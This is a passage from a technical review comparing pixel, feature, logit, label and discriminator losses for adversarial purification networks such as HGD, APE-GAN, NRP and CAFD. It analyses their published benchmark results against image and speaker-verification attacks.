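The pixel loss weights every error equally, whereas the feature loss multiplies each error by the model's sensitivity to that pixel value and adds up the products before squaring. Errors that push an activation in the same direction therefore reinforce each other, and errors that push it in opposite directions cancel out. Liao and colleagues used absolute values instead of squares but weighted the errors in the same way.

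In the linear model with 10,000 inputs, aligned errors shifted the score by 10 and random errors typically shifted it by 0.1, although both gave the same pixel loss. An L1 loss on the score is about a hundred times larger for the aligned errors, so training puts far more weight on removing them.

For the label loss, the expansion is

L(F(x + e), y) ≈ L(F(x), y) + g · e, where g = ∇ₓ L(F(x), y)

The vector g is the gradient whose sign FGSM follows, so this loss is also highest for errors that resemble an attack. Unlike the other two, it has no minimum at zero error. It keeps falling as e moves against g, so D can lower it by adding a perturbation that makes the image easier to classify than the original.

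The expansion also shows which errors these losses do not penalise. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, while an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits. For any one image, the logit loss therefore constrains the error in at most 1,000 directions, to first order, and leaves the rest unconstrained. The last convolutional layer of Inception v3 has 8 × 8 × 2,048 = 131,072 activations, so a feature loss there can constrain many more. These limits hold only for small errors, because the exact losses used in training also depend on curvature, which the expansion leaves out.

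### HGD against oblivious attacks

Liao and colleagues took 30 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and attacked each image in seven ways, which produced the 210,000 training examples. Four attacks used FGSM, three of them on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-50 v2 separately and the fourth on all three models together. The other three attacks used iterated FGSM on the three models together, with two, four or eight steps. Each example had an L∞ budget drawn at random from 1/255 to 16/255. The protected model was a fixed Inception v3.

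The tests used 10,000 new images, attacked with FGSM on Inception v3 and with four-step iterated FGSM on the three training models together. Both methods were then repeated on Inception v4, which was not used in training. All the attacks were generated without taking D into account. The table gives accuracy, and its third row shows results for an Inception v3 that other researchers had adversarially trained with attacks from several models.

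| Defence | Clean images | Training models, 4/255 | Training models, 16/255 | Inception v4, 4/255 | Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
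| Label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The four cleaning networks have the same U-net design and differ only in their losses. Comparing the classifier's features instead of pixels raised accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255 from 13.8% to 67.4%, and the logit and label losses raised it further. With the logit loss, the disturbance in the classifier's final layer was close to that caused by random noise, so the error amplification had largely disappeared.

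HGD also beat adversarial training under every attack in the table. The attacks targeted ordinary classifiers, so neither defence faced an attack designed for it. HGD later failed against attacks on the whole pipeline, and its figures apply only to attackers who do not account for D.

Liao and colleagues call the differences between the three guided losses insignificant. That is fair for the Inception v4 results, since sampling error with 10,000 test images is about half a percentage point. It does not fit the results for attacks on the training models, where the label loss was 5.8 points ahead of the feature loss at 16/255.

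That lead may not carry over to other attacks. At 16/255, the undefended classifier scored 41.0% against the Inception v4 attacks and 14.4% against the others, so the Inception v4 attacks were weaker. The networks trained with the feature and logit losses were accordingly 4.4 and 3.0 points more accurate on them, but the network trained with the label loss was 2.1 points less accurate, which suggests that it had learned something specific to attacks on the training models.

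One possible explanation is label leaking, which Liao and colleagues mention as a known problem with FGSM. When an attacker computes the perturbation from the true label, the perturbation contains information about that label, and a label loss would train D to exploit it. At 4/255, the label-trained defence was slightly more accurate on attacked images (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%).

### New classes, another classifier and the 2017 competition

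Liao and colleagues ran their remaining transfer tests with the logit loss. In one, they trained D on images from 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy at 16/255 was 65.7%, compared with 15.3% without a defence, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The protected classifier had been trained on all 1,000 classes, so the 250 test classes were new only to D. D appears to have learned more about what perturbations look like than about particular objects.

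The cleaning network trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet against the Inception v4 attacks. At 16/255, the ResNet's accuracy was 72.7% with this network, 74.6% with one trained for the ResNet and 48.6% with no cleaning network. On clean images, the network trained with Inception v3 lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 77.4%, while the one trained for the ResNet left it at 78.4%. The test was lenient, because none of the Inception v4 attacks and only some of the others involved a ResNet.

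Google Brain's 2017 competition was a broader test. Each defence faced 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks from the other entrants, on 5,000 images the teams had not seen. HGD came first among 107 teams with a normalised score of 0.953, and the runner-up scored 0.924. HGD was also the fastest of the top five, with an average evaluation time of 50 seconds, compared with 86 to 127 for the others.

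For the winning entry, Liao and colleagues used a feature loss to train a separate cleaning network for each of four classifiers, using 14 kinds of attack at 16/255, and averaged the four classifiers' logits. Two of the classifiers had already been adversarially trained. The result therefore shows that the feature loss worked well as part of a strong system, but not how much the loss contributed to the score.

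### Cleaning that adds noise

Liao and colleagues found that the logit-trained network's outputs were further from the original pixels than the attacked images were. In their plots of the removed perturbation against the true one, the fitted line had a slope of 0.48 for the pixel loss and 1.05 for the logit loss, but the points for the logit loss were widely scattered.

A short calculation explains how the noisier output can be the safer one. Write the attacked image as x′ = x + δ, and suppose that D subtracts kδ plus an unrelated pattern n. The error left in the image is then

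e = (1 − k) δ − n

With k = 0.48, about half of the attacker's perturbation remains, still aligned with the classifier's weights. With k = 1.05, the defence removes slightly more than the whole perturbation, and nearly all of the remaining error is n. This error can be large in the many directions that barely affect the logits, because the logit loss hardly penalises errors there.

Liao and colleagues propose that the network protects the classifier by removing much of the adversarial perturbation and adding a favourable perturbation of its own, so they describe HGD as an "anti-adversarial transformer". The second mechanism is plausible because a logit loss depends only on the error's total effect on the logits. If part of the attack remains, D can lower the loss by adding a different pattern with the opposite effect.

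"Cleaning" is therefore a loose term for what such a network does. The classifier treats the output image much like the original, but a person may find it worse than the attacked image. This matters if anyone looks at the output or passes it on to another system.

Image quality is a poor guide to protection. Chen and Lu compared purifiers on ImageNet by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that rises as the squared pixel error falls. Their pixel-trained MAEP scored 34.80 and the diffusion purifier DiffPure 25.50. They argue that large alterations can remove information the classifier needs, which is reasonable, but HGD shows that a large pixel error can be nearly harmless. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which presents another diffusion purifier, instead reports the distance between purified and original images in the classifier's feature space, on the grounds that an attacked image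 can be close to the original in pixels and still be misclassified.

### Features from an unrelated network

A feature loss does not have to use the protected model. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, took features from VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, to train a cleaning network for a different and much smaller classifier. The idea came from image-editing research, where such losses are known as perceptual losses. The full loss compares three VGG layers and the pixels:

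0.00048 · ‖f₃(x) − f₃(D(x′))‖² + 0.00024 · ‖f₇(x) − f₇(D(x′))‖² + 0.00012 · ‖f₁₀(x) − f₁₀(D(x′))‖² + 0.0013 · ‖x − D(x′)‖²

The subscripts count layers back from the softmax. Each weight is one divided by the number of values in its term. The deepest layer has 2 × 2 × 512 = 2,048 activations, so its weight is 1/2,048, or about 0.00049. The weights turn every sum into an average, so a layer does not dominate merely because it is large. The terms still differ in scale because activations and pixels have different typical sizes.

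VGG's Jacobian replaces the protected model's in the sensitivity calculation. The loss therefore emphasises errors that affect VGG, and it helps only if the same errors affect the protected model. Adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers, which gives some reason to expect this overlap, but it may be small when one network was trained on large colour photographs and the other on tiny greyscale images.

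Sivamani tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM and 100-step PGD, both with an L∞ budget of 0.2. That is about 51/255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence.

| Defence | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 16.1% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| VGG features and pixels | 92.1% | 83.0% | 43.6% | 38.5% |
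| HGD | 95.9% | 83.3% | 48.9% | 42.2% |
| Adversarial training | 96.4% | 92.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

The new loss did slightly worse than HGD in all four tests, as one would expect if the protected model's own sensitivities are the better guide. But the evidence is weak. The undefended accuracies are identical on the two datasets, although one contains handwritten digits and the other animals and vehicles, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. Sivamani also shrank the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels and removed their colour, and the autoencoder compressed each image to 32 numbers, which alone could explain much of the low accuracy on CIFAR-10.

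Sivamani reports no autoencoder trained on the pixel term alone, so the contribution of the VGG terms is unknown. Sivamani also states that training only on attacked images does not affect clean accuracy, but does not report the classifier's clean accuracy with the autoencoder in place.

Sivamani argues that the additional network, VGG-16, makes the defence hard to attack end to end. This does not follow, because VGG-16 is used only during training. The deployed system is still F(D(x)), and an attacker with copies of D and F can compute its gradients without knowing which loss D was trained with.

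### Training the decoder through the classifier

HGD is trained on attacked images with a loss computed inside the classifier. In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) also used the classifier to train their defence, but without attacked images. They first trained an autoencoder to reproduce about 100 million ordinary photographs. Then they froze the encoder and tuned only the decoder, using gradients from the fixed classifier. This stage resembles training with a label loss on clean images.

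The encoder never receives information about classes, so Folz and colleagues reasoned that gradients passing back through it would reflect the structure of the image, such as its edges, and would be of little use to an attacker trying to change the predicted class.

Tuning the decoder raised accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50 scored 76.0% on its own, 72.1% behind the autoencoder trained only to reconstruct, and 75.0% behind the tuned version. For Inception v3, the three figures were 76.9%, 73.8% and 76.8%. Training with the classifier's gradients evidently made the decoder preserve the details that the classifier uses.

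The tuned autoencoder also seems more robust at first than the untuned one when the attack targets the whole pipeline. With ResNet-50 and an L∞ budget of 16/255, accuracy under FGSM was 60.5% with the tuned autoencoder and 48.9% with the untuned one. Under the basic iterative method, with ten steps and a total budget of 10/255, accuracy was 53.6% and 31.3%, respectively.

An attacker can lower accuracy much more by ignoring the autoencoder when computing the attack. Folz and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 alone, then passed the images through the defence. With the basic iterative method and a perturbation whose L2 norm was about 5% of the image's, accuracy was 0%, the same as with no defence. Accuracy was about 50% when attacks of that size were computed through the whole pipeline.

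An attacker who knows the whole system can choose to attack the classifier alone, so the system's robust accuracy against that attacker is 0% in this setting. Accuracy was higher under the whole-pipeline attack only because gradients through the autoencoder were of little use to the attack. Attacking the classifier alone is the ordinary oblivious attack. Folz and colleagues treat it as a hypothetical worst case in which someone has found a way around the autoencoder, though it requires less knowledge than the attack they call white-box.

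Their explanation for the failure is convincing. They trained the decoder to preserve whatever the classifier uses, and a perturbation computed from the classifier's gradients consists of just that. HGD also gets its training signal from the classifier, but its training images contain perturbations that D has to neutralise. A loss that weights errors by the model's sensitivity therefore protects against oblivious attacks only if the training inputs include something like an attack.

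### Speaker verification without class labels

A speaker-verification system has no fixed set of classes. New people can enrol after training, so a loss cannot use class labels for them. The system converts two recordings into embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing each voice, and computes a similarity score between −1 and 1. It accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* replaces the label with the score. Let s(a, b) be the similarity of recordings a and b according to a fixed verifier. The main part of the loss is

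max(0, m − s(x, D(x))) + max(0, m − s(x, D(x′))), with m = 0.9

The first term trains D to preserve the voice in clean recordings, and the second trains it to restore the voice in attacked ones. Each is a feature loss with a hinge that makes it zero once the similarity reaches 0.9, so D need not reproduce the original embedding exactly. A further term penalises the energy of the noise that D produces.

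This purifier predicts a noise pattern suited to the recording, combines it with random Gaussian noise and mixes the result into the input, without trying to reconstruct the original waveform. It is designed to add a favourable perturbation, an effect that was discovered in HGD only after HGD had been designed.

The table gives equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. Lower is better. The attack is MI-FGSM with 50 steps, and the verifier is ECAPA-TDNN, which also guided the training.

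| Purifier | Clean recordings | Oblivious attack | Whole-pipeline attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | not applicable |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure, a diffusion purifier | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, simply added | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| Learned noise, mixed as in a diffusion model | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| The same, with a two-step noise level | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

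Plain Gaussian noise was enough against the oblivious attack, and learning the noise brought no improvement. Learning helped mainly on clean recordings, where the diffusion-style version had an error rate of 1.75%, compared with 2.95% for plain noise. Under the whole-pipeline attack, this version also performed much better than plain noise, but only about as well as AudioPure. Because part of the noise is random, an attacker who averages gradients over many draws might raise these error rates further.

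The loss alone does not explain the robustness, and how the noise is combined with the recording appears to matter at least as much. The version that simply adds its learned noise used the same kind of hinge loss, with a margin of 1.0 and slightly different training attacks, but its error rate was 53.30% under an attack on the whole pipeline.

As with HGD, the defence protected the model but reduced fidelity. A standard measure of perceived speech quality, on which higher is better, fell from 3.78 for the attacked recordings to 1.61 after purification, although the verifier could still identify the voice. A speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 4.69% to 6.15%.

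The purifier also worked with three verifiers that were not used in its training, against oblivious attacks computed separately on each verifier. Error rates were between 0.70% and 2.90% on attacked recordings, and rose by 0.15 to 0.35 points on clean ones. This agrees with HGD's ResNet result, but here the attacks targeted the models that were new to the purifier.

### Choosing where to compare

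The losses differ in what they require and in how much they reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

| Loss | Needs class labels | Model needed in training | Clean result without D, then with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, Liao and colleagues | No | None | 76.7%, 75.3% accuracy |
| Feature, Liao and colleagues | No | Protected model | 76.7%, 76.1% accuracy |
| Logit, Liao and colleagues | No | Protected model | 76.7%, 76.2% accuracy |
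| Label, Liao and colleagues | Yes | Protected model | 76.7%, 74.9% accuracy |
| VGG features and pixels, Sivamani | No | Unrelated classifier | Not reported |
| Similarity score, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor* | No | A speaker verifier | 1.25%, 1.75% equal error rate |

The logit loss has the strongest case when the attacker is unaware of D. It can use unlabelled images, affected clean accuracy the least of HGD's three losses, and gave the best results on attacks from a model not used in training. The label loss is preferable only if the designer expects attacks very similar to the training ones. In theory, it could teach D to correct the classifier's own mistakes, but it gave the lowest clean accuracy of the four losses.

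D's good accuracy on clean images when trained with the feature and logit losses is a little surprising, because Liao and colleagues trained it only on attacked images. The range of budgets may partly explain this. About one training image in sixteen had a budget of just 1/255, so D was also trained on images that needed almost no correction.

Feature, logit and label losses require gradients from a model, which adds computation to every training step. Someone who can reach the protected model only through an online service cannot use these losses unless another model can stand in for it. The transfer results suggest that a stand-in trained for the same task works well, though it did one or two percentage points worse in the ResNet test. Sivamani's results are less encouraging for a stand-in trained on very different images, but the experiment has too many other problems to settle the question.

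## Combining pixel, feature and discriminator losses

Designers combine losses because each one alone leaves some kind of error unpenalised. A pixel loss penalises harmful and harmless errors of the same size equally. A feature or logit loss weights errors by their effect on one network, so the cleaned image may look worse than the attacked one. In the usual combination, a feature loss protects the model's decision, a pixel loss keeps the image close to the original, and a discriminator loss restores fine texture.

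The losses can have opposing effects. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) includes a pixel loss because it smooths the image, which weakens perturbations, and adds a discriminator loss to restore texture. The discriminator loss helps only if the discriminator scores natural texture higher than the attacker's.

### The discriminator loss

A discriminator is a second network that learns to tell cleaned images from real ones. Let q(x) be its raw score for an image x, and let σ be the sigmoid function, which converts a score into a probability. In the standard form, the two networks minimise

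discriminator: −log σ(q(x)) − log(1 − σ(q(D(x′))))

cleaning network: −log σ(q(D(x′)))

The discriminator's loss falls when it scores real images high and cleaned images low, while D's loss falls when the discriminator scores cleaned images high. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network (GAN). The discriminator is used only during training, so the deployed system is still F(D(x)).

In theory, training against a discriminator ends when cleaned images have the same distribution as real ones. This does not require each output to match its original. If half the images show cats and half show dogs, a network that turned every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat would meet the condition, but the classifier would be wrong every time. A discriminator loss therefore needs another term that compares each output with its original.

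An image can have the right content and look real but still fool the classifier. In the linear model with 10,000 inputs, an error of only 0.001 per input, aligned with the weights, shifted the score by 1. If the discriminator cannot detect a pattern this faint, its loss does not train D to remove it. Images also do not need to look real to be classified correctly, as HGD's noisy outputs showed.

The relativistic form compares a cleaned image with a real one. The loss for D becomes

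−log σ(q(D(x′)) − q(x))

Suppose that during training the real image scores 5 and the cleaned one scores 3. The standard loss is −log σ(3), or about 0.05, so D can reduce it very little. The relativistic loss is −log σ(−2), or about 2.13, so D can still reduce it substantially by closing the gap between the scores.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, use an averaged version, which compares each score with the mean score of the opposite group. The conference version of *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* gives the loss for D as

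−log σ(q(D(x′)) − mean q(x)) − log(1 − σ(q(x) − mean q(D(x′))))

Zhou and colleagues chose it because it trains more stably than a standard GAN and generates better images. Neither reason concerns robustness directly.

### APE-GAN: pixels and a discriminator

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained their cleaning network with

0.7 · pixel loss + 0.3 · discriminator loss

The pixel loss is the mean squared error, and the discriminator loss has the standard form. (The paper's printed formula for the discriminator rewards high scores for cleaned images as well as real ones, presumably a misprint.) The discriminator tended to learn faster than D, so D received two updates for each discriminator update.

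APE-GAN was trained on FGSM images with L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for ImageNet. The loss does not use the protected model, although FGSM needs gradients from some classifier. The test attacks were all oblivious. DeepFool searches for the smallest L2 change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. Each cell below gives accuracy without APE-GAN, then with it.

| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
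|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2%, 98.8% | 90.1%, 89.7% | 77.1%, 76.0% |
| FGSM, training budget | 3.7%, 97.2% | 22.2%, 73.6% | 27.1%, 59.9% |
| DeepFool | 2.9%, 97.8% | 1.7%, 80.8% | 1.6%, 54.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.0%, 98.5% | 0.0%, 69.5% | 0.3%, 73.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0.0%, 73.0% | 0.0%, 53.1% | 0.0%, 70.6% |

The protected classifier differs between attacks, so the rows are not directly comparable. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier in the Carlini-Wagner tests had a clean accuracy of only 79.8%, and APE-GAN brought its accuracy under the L2 attack to within about ten points of that figure.

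The defence weakened quickly once FGSM perturbations exceeded the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped from 97.2% at a budget of 0.3 to 79.0% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it dropped from 73.6% at 0.1 to 54.8% at 0.2.

Shen and colleagues did not train APE-GAN without its discriminator, so their results cannot show whether the discriminator helped. They expected squared error, the usual loss for image denoising, to give satisfactory results already. Carlini and Wagner describe APE-GAN as similar to MagNet, except that it uses a GAN to project images onto the data manifold. A more important difference may be that APE-GAN trains on attacked images.

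### NRP: distorting features without labels

Naseer and colleagues call their system the Neural Representation Purifier, or NRP. Its loss is

1 · feature loss + 0.01 · pixel loss + 0.005 · relativistic discriminator loss

The feature loss is the mean absolute difference between a VGG classifier's activations on the cleaned image and its activations on the clean image. The VGG classifier was trained on ImageNet, and its weights stay fixed. It does not have to be the protected model.

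The training attack increases the same distance that the feature loss reduces. It starts from the clean image plus random noise and repeats the step

x′ ← clip( x′ + κ · sign(∇ₓ′ d(f(x′), f(x))) )

Here f gives the VGG activations, d is the distance between them, κ is the step size, and clipping keeps x′ within the L∞ budget. The procedure resembles PGD, with feature distance in place of classification loss. It needs a random start because the distance is zero at the clean image and its gradient there gives no useful direction. The attack never uses the true label, so its perturbations cannot leak the label to D as FGSM's can.

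Naseer and colleagues chose feature distance after comparing how well two attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4. As iterated FGSM took more steps, it fooled Inception v4 less often and distorted its features less. MI-FGSM, the version with momentum, kept its distortion steady and transferred better. They tested several layers as targets for their own attack, and perturbations targeting the third layer of VGG's third block transferred best. At a budget of 16/255, these perturbations lowered the accuracy of an undefended Inception-ResNet v2 from 100% to 14.1%, although the attack used only VGG-16.

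The procedure is described as adversarial training, but the attack distorts the features of a fixed VGG and does not pass through D. The training is therefore not min-max, and D does not learn to withstand attacks on its own weaknesses.

Naseer and colleagues trained on 25,000 unlabelled photographs from MS-COCO, an object-detection dataset. Training took 28 hours on four graphics processors, while the adversarially trained ResNet-152 they used for comparison had taken 52 hours on 128. They left out any direct connection from D's input to its output, like the one in HGD's U-net, because it could carry the perturbation through.

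The next table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. Naseer and colleagues computed the attacks jointly on four ordinary classifiers, with a budget of 16/255, and transferred them to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. They did not account for any cleaning network when computing the attacks. The last column shows results for a momentum attack that also varies and shifts the image during optimisation to improve transfer.

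| Defence in front of the classifier | FGSM | MI-FGSM | Momentum with varied and shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 38.1% | 67.7% | 83.4% |
| APE-GAN | 32.0% | 44.6% | 74.5% |
| HGD | 4.9% | 38.6% | 82.6% |
| NRP | 3.7% | 10.1% | 31.9% |

HGD nearly matched NRP against FGSM, one of HGD's training attacks, but did far worse than NRP against the others. The abstract compares NRP's 31.9% with HGD's 82.6%, where lower is better. APE-GAN is the stronger baseline in that column at 74.5%, which is still much worse than NRP.

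NRP lowered clean accuracy by varying amounts. On a set of images that most of the classifiers already recognised, the same Inception-ResNet v2 fell from 97.8% to 95.6%. On the full ImageNet validation set, ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 73.5% with a version of NRP that adds random noise before cleaning. *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger drop on CIFAR-10, where a VGG16 classifier fell from 92.6% to 79.4%. Image size may partly explain this, since Naseer and colleagues developed NRP on much larger photographs.

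### NRP with detection and segmentation models

If VGG's features capture what other networks also rely on, NRP should protect models that do tasks other than whole-image classification. Naseer and colleagues tested this with Mask R-CNN, which locates objects and traces their outlines. The perturbations came from a generator network trained against a ResNet-152 classifier, with a budget of 16/255. Naseer and most of the same colleagues had designed the generator earlier to produce perturbations that transfer between kinds of image. The scores are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

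| Defence | Detection, clean | Detection, attacked | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 8.1 | 56.8 | 7.3 |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 39.7 | 15.1 | 37.1 | 14.0 |
| NRP | 54.4 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 47.3 |

NRP restored most of the lost precision on both tasks without further training, though it lowered precision on clean images by 5.5 points. The recovery is good evidence that a feature loss can protect models beyond the network that supplies the features. But the attack targeted a classifier rather than the detector. Mask R-CNN's test images also came from MS-COCO, the source of NRP's training photographs, so the experiment tested a change of task more than a change of image type.

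### CAFD: class-activation features and a discriminator

Zhou and colleagues compare activations in the last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance for the predicted class. Let fₖ(x) be channel k of this layer, and let wₖ(x) be its weight in the logit of the class that the network predicts for x. The class-activation features are the products

φₖ(x) = wₖ(x) · fₖ(x)

Adding these products over all channels gives a class activation map, which shows the image regions that support the prediction. The class activation feature denoiser, or CAFD, minimises

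λ₁ · ‖φ(D(x′)) − φ(x)‖₂ + λ₂ · relativistic discriminator loss

On CIFAR-10, λ₁ is 1,000 and λ₂ is 0.005. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, λ₁ is 100. There is no pixel loss.

As in NRP, the training attack maximises the feature distance. It uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and no true labels. The published algorithm starts from the clean image, where the distance is at its minimum, so a working implementation presumably adds a small initial perturbation.

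Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the distance between products with two separate distances, one between the activations f and one between the class weights w. This version did better in every CIFAR-10 test. But w depends only on which class the fixed network ranks first, so a small change in the image usually leaves w unchanged, and the distance between class weights then gives no gradient for training D. If the code follows these definitions, this version is in effect trained with an ordinary feature loss, and the class weighting cannot explain its success.

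The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 classifier, which also supplied CAFD's features. The attacks were oblivious. PGD and AutoAttack had an L∞ budget of 8/255, while DDN searched for a small L2 perturbation.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN | 91.82% | 21.92% | 23.35% | 88.25% |
| HGD | 92.36% | 53.13% | 54.27% | 90.82% |
| CAFD, weighted features | 91.05% | 84.55% | 85.73% | 90.68% |
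| CAFD, separate distances | 91.10% | 87.21% | 88.20% | 90.76% |

These differences come from the training data as well as the losses. Zhou and colleagues trained APE-GAN and HGD on Carlini-Wagner L2 examples, but trained CAFD on L∞ perturbations with the same budget as the PGD and AutoAttack tests. Against DDN, another L2 attack, all four defences are within three points of one another, and the large gaps appear only under L∞ attacks. Much of CAFD's lead may therefore come from its training images.

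CAFD also protected classifiers whose features it had not used. Accuracy was 81.1% with a ResNet-50 and 79.8% with a Wide ResNet under oblivious PGD attacks computed separately on each classifier.

### Reconstruction with feedback from a classifier

*Reconstructive Training for Real-World Robustness in Image Classification* (Patrick, Geyer and colleagues, 2022) combines a pixel loss with a label loss. It describes the fixed VGG-19 classifier as a frozen discriminator, though the network classifies the cleaned image rather than judging its realism. The pixel loss adds a small logarithmic term to the root mean squared error. The gradient of the logarithm grows as the error shrinks, so D still learns to correct small errors for which squared error gives almost no gradient.

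Patrick and colleagues report no ablation, but their ImageNet results suggest label leaking. After training on FGSM images, the defended VGG-19 was 66.5% accurate on clean images, 75.2% under FGSM, 70.9% under PGD and 67.7% under DeepFool. None of the attacks accounted for D. The accuracy under FGSM was higher than even the undefended classifier's 72.2% on clean images. They suggest that D uses information about the true label in the FGSM perturbation. With an Inception v3 classifier, which was not used in training, accuracy was 66.6% on clean images but only 46.6% under FGSM.

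Li, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a cleaning network trained on a label loss alone. Under one of the oblivious attacks in their ablation, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.7% at a budget of 4/255 to 92.2% at 16/255, while the undefended classifier's fell from 52.7% to 34.0%. A stronger attack should lower accuracy unless its perturbation reveals the correct label. The experiments by Patrick and colleagues suggest that adding a pixel loss does not remove this problem.

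### Weighting the terms

The printed weights of a combined loss can be misleading, because the terms may have very different scales. Suppose a feature loss adds up squared differences from two layers of VGG-16, applied to 32 by 32 images. One layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, and a deeper one has 2 × 2 × 512 = 2,048. If the average squared difference is 0.01 in both, the sums are

larger layer: 16,384 × 0.01 = 163.84

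smaller layer: 2,048 × 0.01 = 20.48

If one layer has eight times as many activations as another and both have an average error of 0.01 per activation, the larger layer supplies 89% of the summed loss, even when both layers have a weight of 1. Reducing its error by 12.5% lowers the loss as much as removing the smaller layer's error completely. Training will therefore concentrate on the larger layer, even if the smaller one matters more for the final classification. Dividing each layer's sum by its number of activations, as Sivamani did, makes both terms 0.01. If one layer's activations are typically larger in value, a designer may also need to divide by their typical size.

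The same problem arises between pixel losses. APE-GAN uses mean squared error, which is 0.0001 when every value in a 128 by 128 colour crop is off by 0.01. NRP's printed formula uses the L2 norm, which is 2.2 for the same error. A weight that suits one formula can be thousands of times too large or too small for the other.

APE-GAN weights its pixel loss at 0.7 and its discriminator loss at 0.3, but the discriminator term can still be about 30 times larger. An FGSM image with a budget of 0.1 has a mean squared error of at most 0.01, which contributes at most 0.007 to the total. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 gives a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, which contributes 0.21. Training depends on the gradients of the losses, not their values, so this ratio is only a rough guide to each term's influence.

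The balance can also change during training. Feature and pixel losses shrink as D improves, but the discriminator improves too, so the discriminator loss may stay high. A discriminator term that was minor at the beginning could have much more influence by the end.

### What happened when designers removed a term

An ablation retrains a system with one part removed or replaced. Naseer and colleagues (NRP) and Zhou and colleagues (CAFD) published their ablations as bar charts without exact values, so the effects below are the ones they describe in words.

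| Change | System | Effect under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature loss | NRP | Training did not produce a useful network |
| Remove the feature loss | CAFD | Large loss of accuracy |
| Replace the feature loss with a pixel loss | CAFD | Insufficient protection |
| Remove the pixel loss | NRP | Slight loss of protection |
| Remove the discriminator loss | CAFD | Slight loss of accuracy |
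| Use a standard discriminator instead of a relativistic one | NRP | Less robust |
| Train on FGSM images instead of distorted features | NRP | Less robust |
| Train on Gaussian noise instead of distorted features | NRP | Less robust than with FGSM images |

The importance of the feature loss is the only finding that recurs, and it agrees with the comparison of pixel and feature losses for HGD. However, removing the feature loss from CAFD is a weak test of its importance. This leaves only the discriminator loss, which does not tie the cleaned image to its original, so theory predicts a collapse.

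When Zhou and colleagues replaced CAFD's feature loss with a pixel loss, the resulting network had the same two kinds of loss as APE-GAN and protected the classifier less well than CAFD. If they trained both networks against the same attack, as their description suggests, CAFD's advantage over APE-GAN comes at least partly from its loss.

There is less evidence for the discriminator. Only the CAFD ablation removes it, and CAFD weights the discriminator loss 200,000 times less than the feature loss, so a small effect is unsurprising. The NRP paper changes the type of discriminator but does not test the system without one. The evidence for NRP's pixel loss and for making its discriminator relativistic also comes from a single paper.

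None of these ablations gives a number for clean accuracy. Chen and Lu provide the clearest measurement of how an added term affects it. Their extra pixel loss on clean images raised clean accuracy by more than it lowered robust accuracy against an oblivious attacker. Other added terms have different purposes, such as the normalisation term in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples*, which is meant to reduce the difference between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

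More recent systems also combine losses. *DBLP* (2025) presents a faster diffusion purifier and compares ways of distilling it, which means training it to reproduce a slower model's results. Robust accuracy was 65.1% without a distillation loss, 73.5% with a standard one and 75.6% with one designed for adversarial noise. The ablation table does not specify the attack or the attacker's knowledge, so these accuracies can be compared only with one another. Structural similarity, a measure of image quality, rose in the same order, from 0.726 to 0.749 to 0.766.

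A discriminator has a clearer purpose when people will see the result. In *RemedyGS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) protect a service that builds 3D scenes from users' photographs. The attacker adds rough texture to the photographs so that the service needs far more memory and computing time. Their purifier tended to blur parts of the image, which would spoil the finished scene, so they added a discriminator to recover natural detail. A separate detector sends only suspicious photographs to the purifier, so most clean ones lose no quality.

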